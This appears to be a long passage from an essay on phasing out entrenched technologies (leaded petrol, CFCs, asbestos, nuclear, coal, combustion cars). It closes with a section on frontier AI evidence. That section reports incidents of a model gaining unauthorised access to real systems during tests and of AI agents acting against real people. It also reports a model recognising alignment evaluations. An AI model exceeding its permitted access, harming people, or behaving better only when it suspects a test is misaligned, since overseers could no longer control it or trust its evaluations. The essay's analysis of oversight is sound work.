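The United States began removing lead from petrol largely to protect catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut other pollutants, and General Motors decided to fit these converters, which clean exhaust gases by passing them over platinum. Lead ruins the platinum. General Motors had introduced leaded petrol, but it now needed petrol without lead, and it no longer profited from the additive because it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962.

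Medical officers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a separate rule based on health, in case somebody invented a converter that could tolerate lead. The agency issued one in 1973, ordering refiners to reduce the lead in all petrol in stages. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won at first, but in 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule. The judges held that this law allowed regulators to act before anyone had proved harm. The country finished the phase-out in 1995, 70 years after the conference.

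A similar coincidence occurred in Europe. Britain had moved slowly, possibly because it had Europe's largest factory for lead additives. In 1983, after a well-funded public campaign and shortly before an election, a royal commission recommended that new cars run on unleaded petrol, and the government accepted within half an hour. Germany had already cut lead sharply by 1976, but it supported a complete switch to unleaded petrol because it wanted catalytic converters to reduce the pollution that was killing its forests. In a contribution to Needleman and Gee's chapter, Nigel Haigh says that without both Britain's concern about lead and Germany's about its forests, the European directive of 1985 might not have passed, or might have taken longer.

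Germany then required every filling station to stock unleaded petrol from 1985, and tax incentives made it cheaper than leaded petrol from 1986. By 1995 unleaded petrol had more than 80% of the market in Germany but less than 30% in France. In 2002 a United Nations partnership set out to end leaded petrol worldwide by 2008. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

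Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that controls on familiar pollutants usually catch up eventually. Lead fits this pattern, but its controls took most of a century to catch up, even though few poisons were more familiar.

### What unleaded petrol cost, and what it achieved

The average lead level in American children's blood fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000, a total drop of about 85%. The share of young children with at least 10 micrograms, a level that American health officials later treated as a cause for concern, fell from 78% in the late 1970s to 4% by the early 1990s. Some of the improvement came from removing lead from food cans and household paint. But between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in petrol halved and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%, which is hard to explain without the reduction in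 petrol lead.

Economists have estimated that the fall in blood lead raised average IQ by five or six points, and valued this at $100 billion to $300 billion for the children born in each year. The dollar value depends on how much more people earn for each extra point of IQ, so it is less certain than the blood tests. In 1985 the EPA estimated that the benefits of a further steep cut in the lead in petrol would be worth about ten times its cost.

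Companies had predicted much higher costs. In 1973 an industry advertisement said that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. German researchers later found that their country's lead restrictions had imposed no significant cost on the economy as a whole.

Independent analysts could overestimate the cost too. McEvoy (1979) compared six options for Britain in *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, a thesis that Collingridge supervised. He put the cost of eliminating lead from petrol at about $14 billion in 1976 dollars, counting all future years, and thought a government was unlikely to choose this. He estimated that filters in car exhausts would cost $322 million to $546 million and reduce lead in people's blood by half to three-quarters as much as eliminating it from petrol would. The filters needed little investment,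 so they would also be easier to abandon if researchers later found that lead was harmless.

This was Collingridge's advice in practice, and it led McEvoy towards what now looks like the wrong choice. About 60% of his $14 billion cost estimate was for extra crude oil. He assumed that refiners would keep making fuel of the same quality for the same engines, but carmakers could design engines that ran on lower-quality fuel, and American firms had begun to do so in the early 1970s.

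McEvoy's filters would also have kept leaded petrol on sale, and they would still have let through some lead, which damages catalytic converters. A remedy that is easy to reverse may be attractive partly because it leaves the entrenched technology in place. McEvoy couldn't have known how good the evidence against lead would become, and he said that stronger evidence would justify paying more. Still, the case shows the risk of judging a remedy mainly by how easily people could undo it.

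Collingridge described late control as "costly and slow". Phasing out leaded petrol in rich countries was very slow but cost much less than most people had forecast. Lead continued to harm children during the delay.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Midgley also helped to invent CFCs in the late 1920s. They replaced refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which were poisonous when they leaked. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, air conditioners and foam, and to clean electronics. More than forty years passed before anyone warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, so they are a much better example of the information problem than leaded petrol.

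In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how CFCs could destroy ozone:

1. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks the molecules apart and releases chlorine.
3. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and then becomes free to destroy another, so one atom can destroy many thousands.

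CFCs are chemically stable, which made them safe to use in a kitchen but also let them reach the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. The European Environment Agency notes that scientists found the Antarctic ozone hole largely by chance, during research with another purpose. That is a reason to doubt that deliberate monitoring would detect such effects.

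Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 its members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

CFCs were phased out this quickly partly because only a small number of chemical companies made them, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Governments could control production at a few factories instead of regulating everyone who owned a refrigerator. DuPont resisted strict limits for years. But a company that could make substitutes stood to gain from a treaty that also bound its competitors, and in 1988 DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

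Spray cans could use other gases immediately, and many electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip cleaning them. Substitutes for refrigeration took longer. Several were not ready for sale in 1987, and companies had little reason to finish developing them until the treaty guaranteed a market. Planners who had counted only the substitutes available that year would have overestimated the cost, as McEvoy did with petrol.

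The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. Those countries would lose suppliers and customers, so they had less reason to stay out and take over the market. From 1990, richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch away from CFCs. Every country eventually joined.

The treaty's scheduled reviews allowed governments to start with a modest cut and tighten it later. Experts must review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Members can then vote to speed up the cuts for substances already on the list, and the decision binds every member without new ratification. This made the treaty highly corrigible in Collingridge's sense. A 50% cut would have been too weak to protect the ozone layer, but governments found this out and corrected it within a few years.

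Countries have now ended about 99% of their production and use of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Recovery is slow because the main CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years, and old foam and equipment still leak them.

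Two later problems show why monitoring had to continue. Many companies replaced CFCs with HFCs, which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members agreed to cut HFCs too. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply.

The treaty had all these advantages at once, so it is unclear from this case which mattered most. The case shows that governments can phase out a widely used technology quickly when it has few producers and those producers can profit from the replacement.

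### Asbestos, the slow case

Asbestos is a group of minerals whose heat-resistant fibres made them useful in insulation, roofing and brakes. British factory inspectors warned about the dust in 1898. According to the European Environment Agency, further warnings and calls for studies of workers' deaths followed up to the 1920s, but nobody systematically monitored the effects, although the methods existed. In 1930 a British government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers examined. Researchers established the link with lung cancer in the 1950s, and the link with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, around 1960. Mesothelioma usually appears several decades after exposure, so early users could not have discovered the link quickly even if they had looked for it.

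Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, a century after the inspectors' warning. In the United States, the EPA ordered an end to most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, overturned most of the ban in 1991. The law at the time required the agency to choose the least burdensome way of reducing the risk, and the court ruled that it had not shown it had done so. The EPA knew a great deal about the danger of asbestos by then, but it could not legally impose the ban without also ruling out milder measures. Congress removed that requirement in 2016.

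In 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The agency gave some chlorine manufacturers up to twelve years to replace equipment containing chrysotile. The chemical industry, a steelworkers' union and a coalition of health and firefighters' groups challenged the rule in court. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, reports that on 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because none of the parties had proved it had the right to sue.

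The ban is therefore in force, but the judges did not decide whether the EPA had justified it. Two months earlier, the same court had struck down the agency's rule on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*). So the asbestos rule's survival is weak evidence that American regulators can now ban an established chemical whenever they have good evidence against it.

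American companies had nearly stopped using asbestos long before the 2024 rule, in large part because of lawsuits. Annual use fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes or less by the early 2020s. Gelman traces the modern wave of lawsuits to a 1973 decision, also by the Fifth Circuit, in an insulation installer's case. Claims later bankrupted Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer, and many others. This partly supports Wildavsky's faith in injury law, since the courts made asbestos too expensive to sell. But Short's objection about slow harms still holds, because the courts acted only after millions of people had breathed the fibres.

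### What remains after a ban

The three costs were very different in the three cases.

| | Stopping new use | Replacing the function | Dealing with what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Decades of dispute over the science, then lawsuits | Much cheaper than forecast in rich countries | Lead stays in soil and dust for centuries |
| CFCs | Fairly quick, with few producers and a treaty | Manageable, though some substitutes warm the climate | Old equipment leaks, and the gases last for decades |
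| Asbestos | Very slow, through lawsuits and repeated attempts at a ban | Easy for many products, slower for chlorine plants | Very large amounts are still in buildings |

Gelman notes that the American ban leaves the older asbestos already in buildings unregulated. Removing it is expensive and can release fibres, so owners often do better to seal it and leave it alone until they renovate or demolish the building. Somebody then has to keep a record of where it is, sometimes for decades. In Britain more than 2,000 people a year still die of mesothelioma, mostly because they were exposed to asbestos at work before the ban.

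Models of reversibility usually combine the cost of replacing a technology and the burden of the material it leaves behind into a single exit cost. But replacement may get cheaper as engineers improve the alternatives, while the amount of long-lasting material grows with every year of use. If builders install 100 tonnes of asbestos a year, a ban after ten years stops further installation but leaves 1,000 tonnes in buildings. A ban after thirty years leaves 3,000 tonnes, even if a perfect substitute has become free.

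## Phase-outs of nuclear power, coal and combustion cars

Power stations and cars are harder to phase out than a fuel additive or a refrigerant. A power station can run for forty years or more, and its owners pay for most of it before it opens. Even so, Germany has closed all its nuclear plants and Britain has closed all its coal plants. The European Union set 2035 as the end date for new petrol and diesel cars, but it is now loosening that rule.

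Researchers call this kind of policy *deliberate decline*. In a review with that title, Rosenbloom and Rinscheid (2020) argue that work on cutting carbon emissions has concentrated on helping new technologies grow, and that researchers should also study how societies end old ones. *Technologies in Decline* (2023), edited by Koretsky and colleagues, treats decline as a process of its own rather than a side effect of innovation. The owner of an existing power station has already paid for it and will keep it open as long as sales cover fuel, staff and repairs, even if a better alternative exists.

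### Germany's nuclear exit

Nuclear power was Collingridge's leading example of an inflexible technology. Before 2011 it supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity. Germans had protested against it since the 1970s, and opposition grew after fallout from Chernobyl reached the country in 1986. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to phase out nuclear power. The agreement capped the amount of electricity each reactor could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years, and let owners transfer part of an old plant's allowance to a newer one. The last reactor would have closed by about 2022.

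In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. A few months later, in March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. About 250,000 Germans joined protests, and the government took eight older reactors offline almost immediately. By May it had decided to keep them shut and return to an end date of 2022. Germany let the last three reactors run through one more winter after Russia cut gas supplies, and they closed on 15 April 2023.

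Changing course twice in a year was expensive for Germany. In 2016 its constitutional court upheld most of the 2011 law, but ruled that the state owed the owners some compensation for allowances they could no longer use and for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay them €2.4 billion.

The four companies that owned Germany's reactors opposed the phase-out. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that it cut the operating profits of nuclear plants by $1.6 billion a year, or 35%. The companies had less to lose than this suggests, because they also owned many coal and gas plants, which earned more once the reactors had closed. A new tax on nuclear fuel would also have taken much of the profit from running the reactors for longer.

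### What replaced the reactors

To measure the effects, Jarvis and colleagues estimated how German power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2017, including hourly demand, weather, fuel prices and each plant's running costs. The model predicted each plant's hourly output with and without the closures. They then worked out how much extra fuel each plant had burned and how much pollution this caused, and used existing studies of air pollution and health to estimate how many people the pollution killed.

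| Average effect of the closures | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Nuclear electricity | −53.2 TWh (billion kilowatt-hours) |
| Electricity from hard coal | +28.5 TWh |
| Net imports of electricity | +10.2 TWh |
| Electricity from gas | +8.3 TWh |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | +36.3 million tonnes |
| Deaths from air pollution | More than 1,100 |

Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. This includes $8.7 billion for deaths, valued at $7.9 million each, and $1.8 billion for climate damage. Wholesale electricity prices rose by about 4%.

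The death toll is the least certain of these figures. As a check, Jarvis and colleagues also estimated deaths using readings from pollution monitors near the power stations. That method gave a cost of $4.3 billion a year, which implies about half as many deaths. They preferred the higher figure because the method behind it covered more pollutants and better modelled how pollution spreads. The published version of the study uses data up to 2019 and puts the health costs lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, according to Deschenes in *Out of phase*.

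### The dispute over the German exit

Defenders of Germany's nuclear exit can point out that output from coal plants stayed roughly level between 2010 and 2017, while renewable capacity grew from 52 to 112 gigawatts. Wind and solar power therefore appear to have replaced the reactors.

But a before-and-after comparison can't settle this, because Germany was going to build a lot of wind and solar power anyway. If the reactors had stayed open, that new capacity could have replaced coal instead. The dispute is therefore about how much of the renewable growth the exit caused. After Fukushima, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30% to 35% of electricity. Using this increase as a guide, Jarvis and colleagues tested what would follow if renewable output without the exit had been 30 TWh lower by 2017, a figure they regard as an upper limit. Even if the exit had added 30 TWh of renewable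 output every year, more than 20 TWh of the lost nuclear output would still have had to come from other sources, mostly coal, gas and imports.

Another objection is that the EU caps carbon emissions from power stations. If German coal plants use more permits, fewer are left for everyone else, so Europe's total emissions may rise by less than Germany's. This weakens the climate part of the estimate but not the much larger health part, because a cap on carbon doesn't protect people near a coal plant from its smoke.

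In *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany after the Fukushima accident*, Kharecha and Sato (2019) estimated that the two countries could have prevented about 28,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017 if they had cut coal by as much as they cut nuclear power. The estimate assumes that governments could have closed coal plants as readily as they closed reactors.

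Closing the reactors also had benefits, mainly a lower risk of accidents and less waste to store. Jarvis and colleagues cite estimates that Fukushima will cost Japan $330 billion to $750 billion over forty years. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents of that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the ten reactors that Germany closed by 2017 would have had about a one-in-1,000 chance of such an accident each year, for an expected cost of $0.3 billion to $0.75 billion a year. Two accidents are little evidence for a rate, and an accident in a crowded part of Germany might cost more than Fukushima did. But the expected cost would have to be several times higher to match even the lowest estimate of the health costs.

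Germany showed that a country can abandon one of the least flexible technologies, but it was probably wrong to do so, or at least to do so before closing its coal plants. German law allows coal power until 2038, fifteen years after the last reactor closed. The decision is also hard to reverse, because the owners have started dismantling the reactors.

In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes suggests that this is partly because people can easily picture a nuclear accident, whereas nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. Some people may also reasonably mind a small chance of catastrophe more than a larger but steady loss of life. Better estimates of deaths won't remove that difference in values.

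### Britain's coal exit

The world's first public coal-fired power station opened in London in 1882, and Britain's last, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024. Most of the final decline of British coal power took only a few years.

| Year | Coal's share of British electricity |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 39% |
| 2015 | 22% |
| 2016 | 9% |
| 2019 | 2% |
| 2023 | 1% |

European pollution rules forced some plants to close first. Owners who didn't want to fit equipment to clean a plant's exhaust gases could run it for only 20,000 more hours from 2008, and had to close it by the end of 2015. Several large stations, including Kingsnorth and Didcot A, used up their hours early and closed in 2012 and 2013.

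In April 2013 Britain added its own carbon tax to the European carbon price. The tax began at about £5 per tonne of carbon dioxide and reached about £18 in 2015. A coal plant emits roughly 0.9 tonnes for each megawatt-hour of electricity and a modern gas plant about 0.4, so a tax of £18 added about £16 per megawatt-hour to the cost of coal power and £7 to that of gas power. Gas was also getting cheaper, and the £9 difference was enough to make many gas plants cheaper to run than coal plants. Coal's share fell by more than half in one year, mostly because existing gas plants ran for longer.

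Researchers disagree about how much of this the tax caused. Leroutier (2022), in *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization*, compared Britain with a weighted mix of other European countries whose power-sector emissions had followed a similar path before 2013. British emissions were 20% to 26% lower in an average year up to 2017 than this comparison predicted, and Leroutier attributes at least 80% of the gap to the tax. Abrell, Kosch and Rausch (2022), in *How effective is carbon pricing?*, modelled how individual plants would have run without the tax and found a cut of only about 6% between 2013 and 2016. The estimates probably differ partly because a comparison between countries also includes the effects of plant closures caused by the tax and of other British policies.

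Wind's share of Britain's electricity grew from about 5% in 2012 to more than 25% by 2023, and demand fell. This let Britain close its remaining coal plants without burning much more gas.

The government set a fixed end date late in coal's decline. In November 2015 it proposed to close all coal plants by 2025, on condition that gas could replace them. In 2021, when coal supplied about 2% of electricity, it moved the date forward to October 2024. The date therefore can't explain most of the fall, but it was more useful for preventing a return to coal. During the gas crisis of 2022, the government paid some coal plants to stay on standby for the winter, and they still closed afterwards.

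Britain's coal phase-out was also easier than its speed suggests. Most of its coal plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s, so their owners had long since recovered their investment. The political fight was mostly over too. *Regime destabilisation as the flipside of energy transitions* (Turnheim and Geels, 2012) traces the British coal industry's decline from 1913 to 1997. The country had more than a million coal miners in 1920 but only a few thousand by 2012. Mining towns had suffered most of the harm from the decline decades before anyone set a date for closing the last coal power station.

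### The EU's rule on new cars

The car, Collingridge's original example, is also a current one. In 2023 the EU adopted a law requiring new cars sold from 2035 to emit no carbon dioxide from the exhaust pipe. This effectively bans new petrol and diesel cars, though people may still drive and resell old ones.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to reduce the cut to 90%. Autocar reports that this followed intensive lobbying by governments and by carmakers including Volkswagen, Renault and BMW. The Commission said it wanted to give manufacturers more flexibility "while maintaining the level of ambition", according to the European Parliament's *CO2 emission performance standards for new light duty vehicles and vehicle labelling* (2025). A Council of the EU document explains that carmakers would have had to offset the remaining 10% with credits for renewable fuels and low-carbon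 European steel.

Seven member states asked the Commission in June 2026 not to weaken the targets further (Euronews, *Seven EU countries push Brussels to stick to car emission rules*, 2026). But in November the Parliament's environment committee voted by 48 to 30 for a cut of only 87.5%. Massimiliano Salini, the member in charge of the file, said combustion cars could stay on sale "without compensation obligations" (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*, 2026).

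In early December, Ireland offered a compromise as chair of the talks between governments. According to Income Magazine's *Statele membre UE sunt aproape de un acord privind noi norme climatice*, the compromise would keep the 90% cut, let 4% of a carmaker's vehicles run only on sustainable fuels, and allow more time to meet important targets. Euronews' *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (2026) adds that carmakers would no longer have to offset the other 10%. The governments' ambassadors were due to discuss the draft on 9 December, and the full Parliament expected to vote on its own position later that month. The two sides would then have to negotiate a final text, and the 100% rule remains law until they agree.

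These changes weaken the phase-out without ending it. If a combustion car sold in 2035 emitted as much as the average new car of 2021, a 90% cut would allow about one new car in ten to have a combustion engine, and an 87.5% cut about one in eight. The share would be higher if these cars were hybrids, which have lower official emissions. Almost all the remaining new cars would still have to be electric.

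The revision also bears on the argument for restricting a technology early, which assumes that a government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary. The EU's rule proved easy to loosen, which is an advantage if 100% was too strict. But carmakers that expect governments to loosen such rules have less reason to invest in electric cars, and those that invested early lose part of their advantage over slower rivals.

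European carmakers have more reason to resist a phase-out than DuPont did with CFCs, because Chinese companies are strong rivals in electric cars. Norway, which has no large carmaker, has moved much faster. It taxed combustion cars heavily and spared electric ones, and by 2025 about 96% of new cars sold there were electric, without a legal ban on combustion cars.

### Fast and slow phase-outs compared

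For coal and cars, the dates in this table relate to climate change. The warning for both is a 1979 report on carbon dioxide by the US National Academy of Sciences. The limit for coal is the EU's cap on emissions from power stations, and the limit for cars is the EU's first binding carbon standards for them.

| Technology | First serious warning | First binding limit | End | Main substitute | Producers | Who bore the cost |
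|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1922 | 1973 | 1995 | Unleaded petrol | Very few additive makers, many refiners | Children during the delay, then refiners and drivers |
| CFCs (rich countries) | 1974 | 1978 | 1996 | Other gases, water-based cleaning | Few | Manufacturers and their customers |
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | 1931 | 1999 | Other fibres | Few large manufacturers, many builders | Workers and their families, owners of buildings |
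| Nuclear power (Germany) | 1970s | 2002 | 2023 | Coal, gas and imports, then renewables | Four owners | People exposed to coal smoke, electricity customers, taxpayers |
| Coal power (Britain) | 1979 | 2005 | 2024 | Gas and wind | Under a dozen owners | Electricity customers and, earlier, mining towns |
| New combustion cars (EU) | 1979 | 2009 | None yet | Electric cars | About a dozen large groups | Not yet settled |

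In four of the five completed cases, the phase-out took about two decades from the first binding limit. The exception is asbestos, where the first rules were meant only to control dust in factories, not to reduce use. The time between the warning and the first limit varied much more, from four years for CFCs to 51 for leaded petrol. Other dates are defensible, especially for coal, where limits on sulphur came in 1988. But the pattern suggests that much of the delay comes before the first limit.

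The speed of a phase-out seems to depend more on what producers stand to gain from the substitute than on how few producers there are. Having few producers helped with CFCs, but the few companies behind leaded petrol held off regulation for decades. DuPont and General Motors both changed sides once a substitute suited their business, and Germany's nuclear companies had less to lose because they also owned coal plants.

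A phase-out also wastes less money when the equipment is old. Closing a five-year-old coal plant wastes most of what its owners spent, but little is lost by closing one that opened in 1968. A country can therefore make a phase-out cheaper by stopping construction of new plants well before it closes the old ones. Germany banned new reactors about twenty years before it closed its last one, and by then even the newest had been running for more than thirty years.

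### How much these cases prove

Croy's layout of the dilemma includes the claim that control is not feasible once a technology is at a late stage. Five completed phase-outs refute that claim. They don't refute Collingridge's own, milder claim that late control is "costly and slow", since most of the phase-outs were slow and some were also very costly.

These phase-outs are also mostly successes, and histories tend to cover the ones that succeeded. Sweden decided after a referendum in 1980 to close all its reactors by 2010, but gave up the plan and still runs six. Belgium passed a law in 2003 to end nuclear power and repealed it in 2025. Deschenes notes that South Korea put its phase-out on hold because of worries about energy security.

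Countries that promise a phase-out tend to be those that will find it easiest. *Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell et al., 2019) studied an international alliance of governments that have pledged to give up coal power. The members mined and burned less coal than other countries and had older power stations.

In *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline required for the 1.5°C target*, Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021) identified 147 episodes and pledges of falling fossil fuel use in 105 countries and regions since 1960, and concentrated on 43 in larger energy systems. Most of the fastest declines happened when countries replaced oil with coal, gas or nuclear power because they feared for their supplies. Half of the scenarios that limit global warming to 1.5°C require coal use in Asia to fall faster than fossil fuel use fell in any of those 43 cases.

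## What is known about frontier AI's effects

In most of the completed phase-outs, much of the delay came before the first binding limit, often while people argued about the evidence. Governments are now having a similar argument about frontier AI. In some ways they know more about it than officials knew about the car in 1908, because companies and outside researchers test AI models extensively. But most of these tests measure what current models can do. It is harder to find out what harm the models have caused, and harder still to know what more capable successors would do. An inspector in 1908 could have measured a car's speed and counted road accidents without learning anything about smog.

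### What models can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people take to do each one. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models reached about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

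Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure. METR needs tasks that the best models sometimes fail, and it had few that would take a person several days. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, guessed that the longest time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too low. But the margin of error on that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added harder tasks, so the November figure of 27 hours doesn't show whether the January guess was too low.

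*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, allowed for errors in the figures for how long tasks take humans, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. A measured time horizon of 27 hours could then be anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

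Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Below two minutes and above 30, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so recent doublings of the time horizon probably represent more progress than some earlier ones did.

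People therefore know more about how fast models are improving than about how capable they are, and they know this mainly for work that a computer can check. Developers can train a model on such work by automatically rewarding correct answers, which is harder when people don't agree on what a correct answer is. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

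### From test scores to real effects

A high test score doesn't show what people will be able to do with a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evaluation gap". The report notes that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do biology work in a real laboratory. They gave 77 novices access to AI models from mid-2025 and let another 76 use only the internet. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it.

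So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled results from the separate tasks, and their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial is better evidence than any written exam of what novices can do in a laboratory, but it provides little evidence about what an expert could do with the same models.

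### The harm so far

Evidence of actual harm is uneven. Bengio and colleagues reviewed research published before December 2025, so the findings summarised here are a year old.

| Possible harm | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Scams, fraud and fake intimate images | Many documented cases, but little systematic data on how common or serious they are |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI, but it may help defenders as much as attackers |
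| Manipulation | AI-written text can change beliefs as well as human writing can in experiments; real use is documented but not widespread |
| Lost jobs | No effect on total employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations |
| Dependence on AI companions | Tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show more loneliness and less social contact |
| Loss of human control over AI | Current systems were not capable enough to cause it |

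Even when a harm leaves a complete record, people may take months to find it. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the real internet. Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed some of the relevant records. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

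This is the kind of monitoring Collingridge wanted. Finding the evidence among hundreds of millions of records can take a lot of work, though, and most victims of AI-assisted scams have no transcript to search.

Gathering evidence can also do harm. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that AI agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute was ready to resume most testing by October. Such precautions are sensible, but they slow research on models that keep improving.

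### What more capable models would do

People have to extrapolate from current models to future ones, which they can't yet observe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* as low. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the previous rating was "very low".

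METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed with the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, so their agreement is not very reassuring about the future. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

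A judgement that a model is safe because it can't do much goes out of date as models improve. Anthropic says that abilities and behaviour may change suddenly as models get larger. Similarly, an engineer could be confident that a slow car was safe on a particular bend without knowing whether its brakes worked, but that confidence wouldn't apply to a faster car.

AI companies already know some of what the public doesn't. In autumn 2026, METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Newsroom America reports that METR thought AI might be doubling the rate of progress. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several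 plausible interpretations.

Anthropic had also set an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Two groups with much the same private evidence could therefore be unsure whether the threshold had been crossed. A government can reduce secrecy by requiring disclosure, but the disclosed evidence can still be ambiguous.

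### Why use may not cure the ignorance

Trial and error works less well when a technology changes faster than anyone can study it. Ford sold the Model T from 1908 to 1927, so someone who investigated its effects in 1912 learned things that were still useful in 1920. Hong and colleagues ran their biology trial in the summer of 2025 and published it six months later. At METR's current doubling rate, time horizons would have roughly tripled in those six months. That figure is for software and may not apply to laboratory work, but by publication the models in the trial were no longer the best available.

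Reviews of the evidence can also fall behind AI's progress. The first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, and by October its leaders had to publish an update. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not keep up.

Some findings about AI go out of date faster than others. If researchers learn that students stop checking their work when a chatbot helps them, this will probably be true of the next chatbot too. Findings that AI cannot do something dangerous go out of date much faster, and regulators most need those findings to be current.

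Models can also recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes one test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in actual use.

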